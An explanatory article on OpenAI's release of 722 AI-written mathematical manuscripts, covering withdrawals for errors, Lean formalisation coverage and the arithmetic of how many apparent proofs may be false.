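On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results in the remaining 719 manuscripts have Lean versions.

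The rest depend on ordinary review, most of which has not happened yet. OpenAI acknowledges that some proofs without a Lean version may contain errors. The panel of mathematicians it consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain, because specialists had only had a day to look for them.

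The number of failed attempts matters when a developer reports the best of 200 alloy models or when a proof only looks convincing, but not when Lean has accepted the proof. If a model correctly solved 300 of 4,000 problems and wrote plausible but false proofs for 2% of the rest, 74 of its 374 apparent successes, or about a fifth, would be false.

If each family has one main result, about 156 main results had a Lean version in October. For those, specialists need to check that the formal statement matches the problem and that the result is new. For the other 216 or so, they must follow the written proof or wait until someone formalises it.
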